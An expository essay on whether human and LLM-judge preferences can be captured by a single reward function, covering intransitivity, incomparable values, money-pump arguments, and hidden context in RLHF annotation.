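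Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if a student chose it more than half the time. The first student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but *a* over *e* only 15%. By this definition, six of the eight students had intransitive preferences, all in the predicted direction, and five of the six were statistically significant on his test. In a second experiment, on choosing college applicants, he kept 15 of 36 students, and 31% of their triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% he would have expected from noisy but transitive choosers. None of them had noticed, and when he explained the rule to one, the student called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

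Because of the screening, these results don't show how common intransitivity is. Tversky only set out to show that an experimenter could produce it reliably. He also proved a theorem about one way it might arise, in which people compare two options one dimension at a time, convert each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. With three or more dimensions, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the difference. In that case the method gives the same answers as scoring each option separately. If people ignore small differences on even one dimension, a suitable set of options will produce a cycle.

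Tversky thought people are more likely to compare options dimension by dimension when they see the options' features side by side, and to score each option as a whole when they see one at a time. Pairwise annotation puts two responses next to each other, so the format may encourage cyclic preferences.

### When noisy choices form a cycle

Recorded choices can form a cycle even if the annotator has no intransitive preferences. The simplest reason is error. Someone who flips a coin for each of the three comparisons among three options produces a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. Someone with one fixed ranking who gets each comparison wrong 10% of the time produces a cycle 9% of the time.

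Repetition averages out such errors, but it doesn't help if the person's ranking changes. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a dissertation adviser who always meets her student at whichever of two places is nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings in turn. Her preferences are transitive on every day, but over the term she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three.

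An annotator can do the same with the three responses in the table. She ranks them A, B, C by accuracy; C, A, B by clarity; and B, C, A by tone. If she judges each comparison by one of these criteria, picked at random, she prefers A to B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B to C and C to A. The annotator with the two-out-of-three rule gives those answers every time.

The rates can therefore distinguish the two annotators. Any ranking of three responses agrees with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". So if all her choices come from rankings, however often the ranking changes, the rates must satisfy

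$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2,$$

and likewise for the opposite cycle. The annotator with changing criteria reaches exactly 2, and the one with the fixed rule reaches 3. The condition is sometimes stricter than Tversky's. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% has a clear majority ranking, but her rates add up to 2.1, so no mixture of rankings can explain them.

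For Tversky's first student, the sum for gambles *a*, *c* and *e* is 2.15. Regenwetter and colleagues found that, with only 20 repetitions, chance could easily account for the excess. Six of the eight students broke the condition somewhere, but only one did so significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues also report that Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky's own test was faulty, and that only one of the violations he found survived a correct test. Regenwetter's team then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets broke the condition significantly, and both came from the same student.

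Their results also show that a count of cycles can be misleading. One student produced 49 cycles in 200 triples, about as many as coin flips would, and still satisfied the condition perfectly. But the model of changing rankings also fits anyone who chooses at random, so a good fit doesn't show that a person has a ranking at each moment. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture containing intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

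To distinguish errors from genuine cycles, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked each question twice in a session. If someone's true preferences stay fixed during the session, how often her two answers differ indicates her error rate, and a genuine cycle should recur. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) trace the long dispute over Tversky's conclusion to an analysis that did not allow for participants having different true preference orders. In three new tests, Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any version of Tversky's rule. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, say that early replications supported Tversky but later research cast doubt on his evidence.

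The evidence that individual people have stable cyclic preferences is thin, but papers that propose reward models for cyclic preferences tend to present such preferences as established. For example, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Tversky's experiment for the claim that human preferences are often cyclic.

A changing ranking is still a problem for a reward model. The annotator who switches between criteria has a reward function at every moment, but no single reward function induces her majority choices over a week. Developers who ask each question once can't tell whether she follows a cyclic rule, changes her mind or makes mistakes.

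### Cycles in the verdicts of model judges

Language models now make many of the comparisons, and researchers can query them repeatedly. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models judge responses to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. For each instruction, the judges compared every pair of responses from three models, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the verdicts. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles, which gives 56 triples per article. The table shows their results for coherence, one of four criteria.

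| Judge | Intransitive triples | Study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | Gupta and Kumar |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | Gupta and Kumar |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | Gupta and Kumar |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | Gupta and Kumar |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles was close to the 25% expected from coin flips. The reason is position bias, a tendency to favour the response in a particular position, first or second. For over 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts changed when the responses swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo had much less of this bias, and its cycles were most common when the three responses came from models of similar quality. But it also produced some cycles where none of its verdicts depended on position. Of the remedies Xu and colleagues tried, a checklist of things to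 look for helped slightly, while asking the judge to reason step by step or allowing it to declare a tie made intransitivity more common.

Gupta and Kumar stress that low average rates hide inconsistency in individual articles, because between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. Much of this is expected, since each article has 56 triples. A rate of 0.8% spread evenly would put a cycle in about 36% of articles, and the figure for Llama was 33%. Mistral-Small supports their point better. Its cycles were more concentrated, appearing in half of the articles when an even spread would have put them in about 90%, and in the worst article 30% of the triples were cyclic. Removing the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible did not consistently bring the rankings closer to human rankings.

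These rates are no higher than a judge with one fixed ranking and a modest error rate would produce. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether error explains all the inconsistency. Seven openly available models compared all pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. If each item has a single score and all the inconsistency comes from independent noise, then whenever A beats B and B beats C more often than not, A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The models violated this condition more than chance would explain in nearly every case, even with the wording and the order held fixed.

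An annotator can break this condition without having cyclic preferences. The annotator in the previous section, who chose at rates of 60%, 60% and 55%, breaks it even though her preferences form an ordering. Chawla and colleagues also found cycles. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

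One paper proposes that a model contains several rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. This account often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The paper calls this result "plural preferences", but its own figures make that interpretation doubtful. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, although only one ranking is correct, while fitting Gemma 4 31B's answers to the moral dilemmas took just one. The multiple rankings of city populations seem to reflect patchy knowledge more than plural values.

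Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied the condition on changing rankings to language models. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity and presenting each pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model. The majority choices formed a ranking in 36 sets, which would happen with random answers only about once in 400 sets. Only 13 sets were consistent with a mixture of rankings. People did far better on the same kind of test, but the comparison favors them, because their choices were judged by a statistical test on 20 repetitions, which can miss small violations of the condition that are visible in exact probabilities.

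Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests. For three of those four, the averaged ranking did not match any of the model's individual sets. Averaging can thus create an ordering the judge never used, just as it created a cycle the adviser never had. The models were not allowed to reason before answering, so these results may not carry over to judges that do.

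### The money pump

Wasson and colleagues regard an annotator with cyclic preferences as irrational and cite the money pump, the best-known argument for this view. Whether she is irrational matters because a reward model's ranking must differ from her preferences on at least one pair. If her cycle is a mistake, that difference may be an improvement.

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and owns A. A trader offers her C in exchange for A, then B in exchange for C, and she accepts both. He then offers A in exchange for B and a small fee, and she accepts again. She now has what she started with, minus the fee. The argument rests on four premises:

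1. She strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
2. She prefers A to B by enough that she would still prefer A after paying some small fee.
3. At each offer she chooses what she prefers.
4. It is irrational to end up with A minus a fee when she could have kept A for nothing.

One objection to the third premise is that she can look ahead. If she sees that taking B will lead her to pay for A, the second offer is effectively a choice between C and A minus the fee. She prefers C, so she keeps it and loses nothing.

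Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this in 2020 with a pump that works on people who look ahead. She again owns A, and the trader announces three offers in advance. First, she can pay a small fee to keep A and end the dealings. If she declines, she can swap A for B, which also ends them. If she declines again, she can swap A for C. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, since she prefers it to A. The second offer is then a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus the fee and B, so she pays. If she had turned down all three offers, she would have kept A for free.

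She might instead decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that decision. Edward McClennen defended such "resolute" choice. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), replies that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still bring about, not on past plans or offers. When the last offer comes, she can have C or A, and she prefers C. To refuse it, she must either act against that preference or no longer have it. The dispute is then over whether a past plan can be a reason to choose the less preferred option, and many defenders of resolute choice think it can.

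The options may also change between comparisons. Keeping A after refusing C might feel different from owning A, perhaps because of regret. In that case the "A" she prefers to B and the "A" she ranks below C are different outcomes, and her preferences contain no cycle. Taken too far, this defence means that transitivity rules nothing out, since anyone could remove any cycle by relabelling the outcomes. In 1991, John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Regret might pass that test, but the mere fact that C was on offer would need further justification.

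An annotator makes no trades, so nobody can use her intransitive preferences to take her money. If the money-pump argument succeeds, it shows only that at least one of her three judgements needs revising, without identifying which one.

### Whether "better than" can form a cycle

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that a cycle may involve no mistake, because "better than" is not transitive. Their main arguments use a spectrum of cases, such as one that begins with two years of torture. A slightly milder pain that lasts a hundred times as long seems worse than the torture, and an even milder pain that lasts a hundred times longer still seems worse than that. After enough steps, the pain is only a mild itch that lasts for an immense time. If "worse than" were transitive, the itch would be worse than the torture. Rachels and Temkin find that incredible, and would rather give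 up transitivity than any of the individual comparisons.

Temkin's explanation is that different considerations matter for different pairs. When two pains are almost equally intense, the longer one is worse, and when their intensities are far apart, the more intense one is worse. The students in Tversky's experiment treated prizes and chances in much the same way. In 2006, Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore used this similarity to object to Temkin's argument. If people habitually ignore small differences on one dimension, their confidence in each comparison may come from that habit and not from the pains themselves.

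A transitive scale of badness can fit all but one of the steps. Suppose pain of intensity $s$ can never do more than $s$ units of harm, however long it lasts, and that two years of torture at intensity 100 does 90 units. If intensity falls by one unit per step, the first few pains can each be worse than the one before. This must fail by the time intensity reaches 90, because a pain of that intensity can do at most 90 units of harm, and if every earlier step made the pain worse, the one before it already does more. Nothing distinguishes the step that fails, so all the steps look equally convincing. This reply requires accepting that at some point, making a pain slightly milder and a hundred times longer does not make it worse.

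Broome objects instead that comparatives are transitive because of what they mean. If one thing is hotter than a second and the second is hotter than a third, then the first is hotter than the third, and the same holds for "better than". Temkin replies that this assumes each outcome has its own degree of goodness, as each object has its own temperature, and he rejects that view.

An annotator can face a similar spectrum when comparing a series of medical answers, each of which drops one minor caveat and is much easier to read than the one before. Suppose she prefers each answer to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last, which has become misleading. Broome would say that at least one of these judgements is wrong. If Temkin is right, they could all be correct, and any reward function would then misrank at least one pair.

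## Responses and values that cannot be ranked against each other

A reward function can also represent an annotator's preferences only if, for every pair of responses, she prefers one or judges them equally good. Suppose a user has written a first short story and asks whether it is any good. The candid response plainly explains why the plot collapses halfway through, while the gentle response mostly praises the dialogue and hints at the problem with the plot. An annotator reads both carefully and doesn't think either is better, but she doesn't think they are equally good either, so her preferences are *incomplete*.

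Incompleteness is easy to confuse with indifference and with ignorance. An indifferent annotator has ranked the two responses as equally good. An ignorant annotator lacks a fact. If two answers recommend different doses of a medicine, she may not know which to prefer until she looks up the dose. With the short story, there may be nothing to look up. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang argues that the choice would still have been hard if the student could have foreseen exactly what he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, because he would still have had to weigh one against the other.

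### The small-improvement argument

To test whether the annotator is indifferent between the candid and gentle responses, we can show her a third response, the candid one with an added suggestion for repairing the plot. She prefers it to the original candid response. If the original and the gentle response were equally good to her, the improved one would also be better than the gentle one, because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other. But she still can't say whether the improved response or the gentle one is better, so she didn't regard the candid and gentle responses as equals.

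Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces it to the 1950s, when Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz gave a well-known example in 1986. Someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist may think neither is better, and may still think so if the legal career is made slightly better.

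The argument can mislead when an annotator doesn't notice small differences, as with the responses of 100, 108 and 116 words. A second improvement distinguishes this case from one where she is torn between values. If she only misses small differences, two noticeable improvements always make a response better, in her view, than one she couldn't initially tell it apart from. For example, if the 116-word response is cut to 100 words and then to 88, she prefers it to the 108-word one. An annotator torn between candour and gentleness may still be torn after two improvements, or even five.

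Improving one of two responses, however many times, does not cleanly show whether an annotator's preferences are incomplete or the annotator doesn't know which response is better, because someone who doesn't know which of two doses is right won't be swayed by better punctuation in one of the answers.

### What a single reward does with an unranked pair

Suppose the interface makes the annotator choose, and she picks at random when she is torn. The gentle response then wins half the time against each of the candid ones. Between the candid ones, she picks the improved version 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no reward function can produce all three rates, because the two even splits require all three responses to have the same reward, while the 95% rate requires the improved version's reward to be about 2.9 higher than the original's.

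If developers fit the model to equal numbers of each comparison, the rewards are about 0.66 for the improved candid response, 0 for the gentle one and −0.66 for the original candid one. The predicted rate for the pair she was sure about falls from 95% to 79%. For each pair she couldn't rank, the model predicts a preference of about two to one, and training the policy with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the higher-scoring response's odds by more than 700.

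She might instead break every deadlock by picking the gentler response. Her choices then follow a ranking, with the gentle response first, the improved candid one second and the original last. A reward function can represent that ranking exactly, and nobody could tell from the data that she had hesitated.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly argues that forcing people to choose between options they can't compare can make a fully rational person look only boundedly rational. For example, a developer would see that the annotator who picks at random answers reliably on one pair and randomly on the other two, and might attribute the random answers to carelessness.

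### What the gap might be

Philosophers disagree about such cases. Raz holds that the options are incomparable, and that some relationships depend on people seeing them that way. In his view, someone who is indignant at an offer of money to leave her spouse for a month thinks that companionship and money can't be compared, and this belief is part of what makes her capable of companionship. She need not think that companionship is worth more than money, so this is not a lexicographic ordering with companionship first. Ruth Chang objects that Raz's account makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

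Chang herself thinks the options are comparable, but by a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being *on a par*. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang claims that a small difference in a single respect can't turn comparable things into incomparable ones, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. On her view, neither was more creative and they weren't equally creative, so they are on a par. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". One could argue by similar steps that a heap of sand is still a heap when only one grain is left.

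John Broome thinks the whole phenomenon is vagueness. It may be neither true nor false that the candid response is better than the gentle one, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald, even after we count his hairs. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, claims that the argument can't distinguish this kind of vagueness from incomparability. Broome also argues that vagueness and incommensurability can't both exist, but his proof relies on a principle about comparatives to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples.

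A fourth view is that the options have a ranking that people don't know. Wang rejects this view and describes it as a minority position.

These views imply different targets for a reward model. If a ranking exists but is unknown, then a correct reward function exists too, and the annotator's failure to rank the pair is missing data. If Broome is right, the comparison is vague, and developers can choose among many reward functions that each make it precise in a different way, none of them uniquely correct. If Raz or Chang is right, every reward function is wrong about the pair, because it must score one response higher or score them equally. All of these views are consistent with the annotator's own preferences being incomplete, so she is not reward-inducible on any of them.

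### A set of rewards that must agree

A set of reward functions can represent incomplete preferences that a single function can't. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed that when a person's preferences over gambles are incomplete, some utility function still gives a higher number to whichever gamble she prefers, under fairly mild conditions. But that function also assigns numbers to the gambles she left unranked, so it doesn't show which pairs those are. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok represented such preferences exactly with a set of utility functions. The person finds one gamble at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value.

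Without gambles, the proof is short. For each response $z$, take the function that gives 1 to every response at least as good as $z$ and 0 to all others. Suppose $y$ is at least as good as $y'$. By transitivity, $y$ gets a 1 wherever $y'$ does, so no function gives $y'$ the higher number. Conversely, suppose no function gives $y'$ the higher number. The function for $y'$ gives $y'$ a 1, so it must also give $y$ a 1, which means $y$ is at least as good as $y'$.

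The functions might weight the same values differently. Suppose the annotator scores responses out of 10 for candour and kindness, and accepts any weighting that gives each value between 40% and 60% of the weight.

| Response | Candour | Kindness | Total with 60% on candour | Total with 60% on kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Improved candid | 9 | 2 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Gentle | 3 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
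| Candid but kinder | 9 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.6 |

Both weightings put the improved candid response above the original, so she prefers it. Each of these beats the gentle response on only one weighting, so she leaves those pairs unranked. The last response beats the gentle one on both weightings, which shows that a large enough improvement can produce a preference. Any ranking that holds on both weightings also holds on every weighting between them. An even weighting gives the gentle response 5.5, the original candid one 5.0 and the improved one 5.5. A developer who used it as the only reward would be claiming that the gentle response is better than the original and exactly as good as the improved version, and the annotator accepts neither claim.

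Rabinowicz notes that calling such options "incommensurable" is somewhat arbitrary, because lists of numbers might still represent them. Which options the annotator can rank depends on the range of weights she accepts. If she accepted every possible weighting, she could rank two options only when one was at least as good on both values. Wang points out that she then could not rank preventing the Holocaust above having a piece of cake, because the cake is better in one respect.

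Wang suggests building AI systems on this principle, with several reward models that weight the same objectives slightly differently. If all the models score the same option highest, the system prefers it, and if they conflict, the system treats the choice as hard. Wang has not tested this idea. Reward models also disagree when trained on too little data, so a conflict would not by itself show that the options are incomparable.

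### What forced choices and dropped ties lose

Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, which had no midpoint and so forced annotators to favor one response. The eight-point scale can't record that an annotator was unable to compare two responses. On the five-point scale, the annotator can choose a tie, but the data then doesn't distinguish pairs they can't compare from pairs they find equally good.

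Wang doubts that a separate "can't compare" button would solve this on a large scale, because annotators would need to tell incomparability from indifference and uncertainty, and few people have thought about the distinction. He also argues that choices alone can't separate the three, which seems too pessimistic about indifference. Developers could include slightly improved versions of some responses and offer a "no preference" button. Suppose an annotator answers "no preference" when comparing the gentle response with either the original candid response or an improved version of it, but prefers the improved candid response to the original. Her answers show that she isn't indifferent, even if she doesn't know the word "incomparable", but uncertainty is harder to rule out.

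Changing the options can greatly change the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically shifted the distribution of answers. Some of the people who choose that option have no opinion, which is a different problem from being torn after considering both sides.

Developers who do record ties or incomparable pairs must still decide how to handle them. Counting each as half a vote for either side produces the same data as an annotator who picks at random, so it leads to the same contradiction. Dropping them, as Christiano and colleagues did with incomparable pairs, avoids the contradiction. The earlier construction, which adds to a response's reward for every response it beats, still gives the preferred response the higher reward when preferences are incomplete but transitive.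 However, it also assigns rewards to responses that the annotator left unranked against each other.

Those rewards may have little to do with the preferences of the annotator in the table. Every comparison she is willing to make is consistent with any weight on candour from 40% to 60%. Once developers drop the unranked pairs, nothing in her ranking favours one of these weights over another. The fitted weight then depends on which easy comparisons happened to be common, or on other annotators with firmer views about candour.

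### Whether plural values fit on one scale

People sometimes cannot rank two options or call them equally good, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces these gaps to the values behind their preferences. People judge options by several distinct values, and using a scalar reward assumes that they can always trade one value against another at some rate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that sometimes no such rate exists, as when someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in practice, and they deny that rationality requires people to fill the gaps. They conclude that a scalar reward is at best an approximation. They reject it as a target for a general assistant, though it may be good enough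 for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to weigh quality against cost.

The claim about rationality is disputed, because Gustafsson has a money-pump argument for completeness as well as one for transitivity. Someone with the improved candid response might swap it for the gentle one, since she doesn't prefer what she has, and then swap the gentle one for the original candid response for the same reason, ending up with something worse than she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Having given up the improved candid response, she would refuse the original. This rule makes her choice depend on the past, which Gustafsson rejects, as he does for resolute choice. But she is still better off than someone with cyclic preferences, who has a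 reason to make each of the losing trades, while she is only permitted to make them.

Another objection comes from revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people prefer from what they choose. An assistant has to send the writer something, and whatever it sends strikes some balance between candour and kindness. On this view, refusing to put the two values on one scale only hides the trade-off.

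The objection is right that a choice is unavoidable, and a single reward is often an acceptable way to make it. If the reward respects every preference the annotator has, she will never prefer an available alternative to the highest-scoring response. That is enough to justify the choice by the standard Amartya Sen calls maximisation, which requires only that no alternative be better.

A choice between two options doesn't necessarily reveal a rate of exchange between the values involved. Wang points out that someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it while deliberating. People can also choose sensibly in ways that no single scale explains. Suppose an editor always keeps the draft she already has when she is torn between two. She keeps a candid draft when offered a gentle one, and on another day keeps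 the gentle draft when offered an improved version of the candid one. To explain both choices, a scale would have to rate the original candid draft at least as highly as the improved one, even though she considers the improved one better.

When annotators cannot rank two responses, a single reward also tends to settle the conflict the same way every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that AI systems might reliably promote some outcomes over others before people have formed a preference between them. A language model that always favours gentleness affects everyone who asks it for feedback, whereas one editor's arbitrary choice affects only one writer. If developers knew that annotators were torn, they could train the model to ask writers which kind of feedback they want.

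### What the annotations are for

How much is lost also depends on why developers consult annotators. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In *extension*, annotators apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to decide. In *evidence*, annotators' answers are evidence about something else, such as a fact or the views of a community. In *authority*, annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the public. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, partly because Ouyang and colleagues preferred annotators who agreed with them.

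Under extension, forcing a choice does little harm if the developers have a view, because they can overrule the annotator. But they can still learn from an unranked pair that their instructions don't cover the case. If they force a choice, the annotator chooses by her own taste, and the developers may never notice that the instructions were incomplete.

When annotators provide evidence about facts, such as the correct dose of a medicine, they usually leave a pair unranked because they don't know the answer. Developers lose little by dropping the pair, but do better to ask someone with the relevant expertise, as Coyne recommends. They lose more by dropping it when annotators provide evidence about a community's views. Coyne argues that developers should then keep the share of annotators on each side, because the aim is to estimate the spread of opinion. Forced choices distort that spread.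 If 100 people are torn and pick at random, they split about evenly, just like a group in which 50 firmly want candour and 50 firmly want gentleness. The first group would accept either response, but half of the second would object to whichever one the developers chose.

In discussing authority, Coyne compares annotators to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developers to some degree. Legislators can usually abstain, but an annotator who can't has to cast a vote, which developers could later cite as a public mandate for gentleness that she never gave. If she could have left the pair unranked, the decision and the responsibility for it would have stayed with the developers or the user.

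The short story does not clearly belong to one role. Coyne would largely leave tone to developers and give politically controversial questions to a representative group. Whether an assistant should soften an unwelcome truth is partly a question of tone and partly one on which reasonable people disagree. Coyne generally advises collecting annotations separately for each value, using whichever role suits it. Someone must still decide how to weigh candour against kindness, and Coyne thinks developers have to choose among the same three roles for that decision too.

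## Preferences that change with the context

A writer who is about to submit her short story may need the candid response, while one who has just finished a first draft may need the gentle one. An annotator who knew which writer she was reading for could easily rank the two responses, and would rank them differently for each writer. Whether a reward function can represent this depends on whether its inputs include what changed. The standard reward $r(x,y)$ takes only a prompt and a response.

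| What changes | Example | Does $r(x,y)$ have a place for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The writer mentions her deadline | Yes, as part of $x$ |
| Unrecorded facts about the user or her purpose | The annotator imagines a deadline | No |
| The other responses on offer | A third, harsher review appears on the screen | No |
| The wording of the question | "Which is more useful?" or "Which is kinder?" | No |

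A preference that changes with the prompt therefore does not violate the assumption. Everything else in the table can affect the annotator's choice without being an input to the reward model.

### Facts missing from the data

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. An annotator's preferences can be represented by a reward function within each hidden context even when no single reward function represents them across all contexts.

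Suppose a user asks how a medicine works, and the annotator compares a technical, an intermediate and a plain answer. She pictures the user as a doctor three times out of four and as a patient otherwise. Her rewards for the three answers are 4, 2 and 0 for a doctor, and 0, 2 and 4 for a patient. In either case she follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Over many comparisons, she picks the technical answer over the intermediate one 69% of the time, the intermediate over the plain one 69%, and the technical over the plain one 74%. No single reward function can produce these rates under the Bradley-Terry formula, because the log-odds would have to add up, which would make the third rate 83%.

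Her majority choices still form an ordering, but with three contexts they can form a cycle, as they did for the annotator who judged each comparison by accuracy, clarity or tone, chosen at random.

The annotator's identity and the instructions she received can also be hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students with college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The comparisons don't record income, and the fitted reward ranks responses by how often they win on average. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, even to the students who depend on it.

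Their remedy, distributional preference learning, makes the reward model output a probability distribution over scores for each response. In one version this is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model predicts

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that is excellent in one context and terrible in another should get a large $\sigma$. The other version, called categorical, spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores. More data need not shrink the spread, because it represents disagreement between contexts and not a shortage of comparisons.

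They tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model's input did not include which criterion was used. In the categorical version, the responses themselves accounted for 63% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness alone, 53% for harmlessness alone, and 41% for both together. The drop suggests that something relevant is missing from the combined data.

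They then scored pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful reply. The cautious score in the table is the first percentile of a reply's distribution, so a reply scores well only if it does well in nearly every context.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
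|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, ordinary score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the caution, since without it the new model did worse than the standard one. These figures measure how reward models score prepared replies, and a chatbot trained on those scores might behave differently.

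A more basic limit is that the method draws the scores of two responses independently, although a single context governs both. When the score distributions are normal, the model always predicts that a majority will prefer the response with the higher mean, so it cannot represent a cycle. A wide distribution shows that a response is contested, but not what a particular user wants.

### Adding the context to the input

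If developers can find out the hidden context, they can add it to the prompt. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed first identifying a context and then judging the responses in light of it. They think many, perhaps most, comparisons require what Amartya Sen called a "non-basic" judgement, one that further facts could reverse.

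The two steps can go wrong separately. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in reward between two responses in the actual context $c$, let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the model's estimate of it, and let $\hat c$ be the context that the model guesses. Then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the model were given the context. The second is the effect of predicting the context incorrectly. A more detailed context tends to make the responses easier to judge, but it also tends to be harder to predict. In the extreme case, the context specifies which response is better, so nothing is left to judge, but predicting that context is as hard as the original problem.

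To test the judging step, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. In one example, the prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student preparing for a nutrition class should prefer the essay about vitamins and history, while a student entering a business competition should prefer the essay about sales. People who checked 100 examples of each type agreed with the labels at least 95% of the time.

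Without the context, every model was right about half the time, as intended. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose to 90% when the context was a short criterion and to 75% when it was a description of the user's situation. A much smaller reward model trained on such examples reached 98.5% and 96%, respectively. An unusual context had little effect on some models. One small Llama model was told to give higher ratings to bad responses, but its ratings still matched the original preferences 86% of the time on one test set.

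Finding the context seems harder than using it. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, and had GPT-4 guess a context from the prompt and the two responses. This raised their model's accuracy from 77.2% to only 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which response the user had picked, but a context written with that knowledge can reveal the user's choice.

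A user's earlier choices are a fairer source of context. The researchers invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons as each user would, and then inferred the profiles from samples of those labels. Their model agreed with 53% of the labels when given no profile, 76% when given a profile inferred from 32 comparisons, and 80% when given the true profile.

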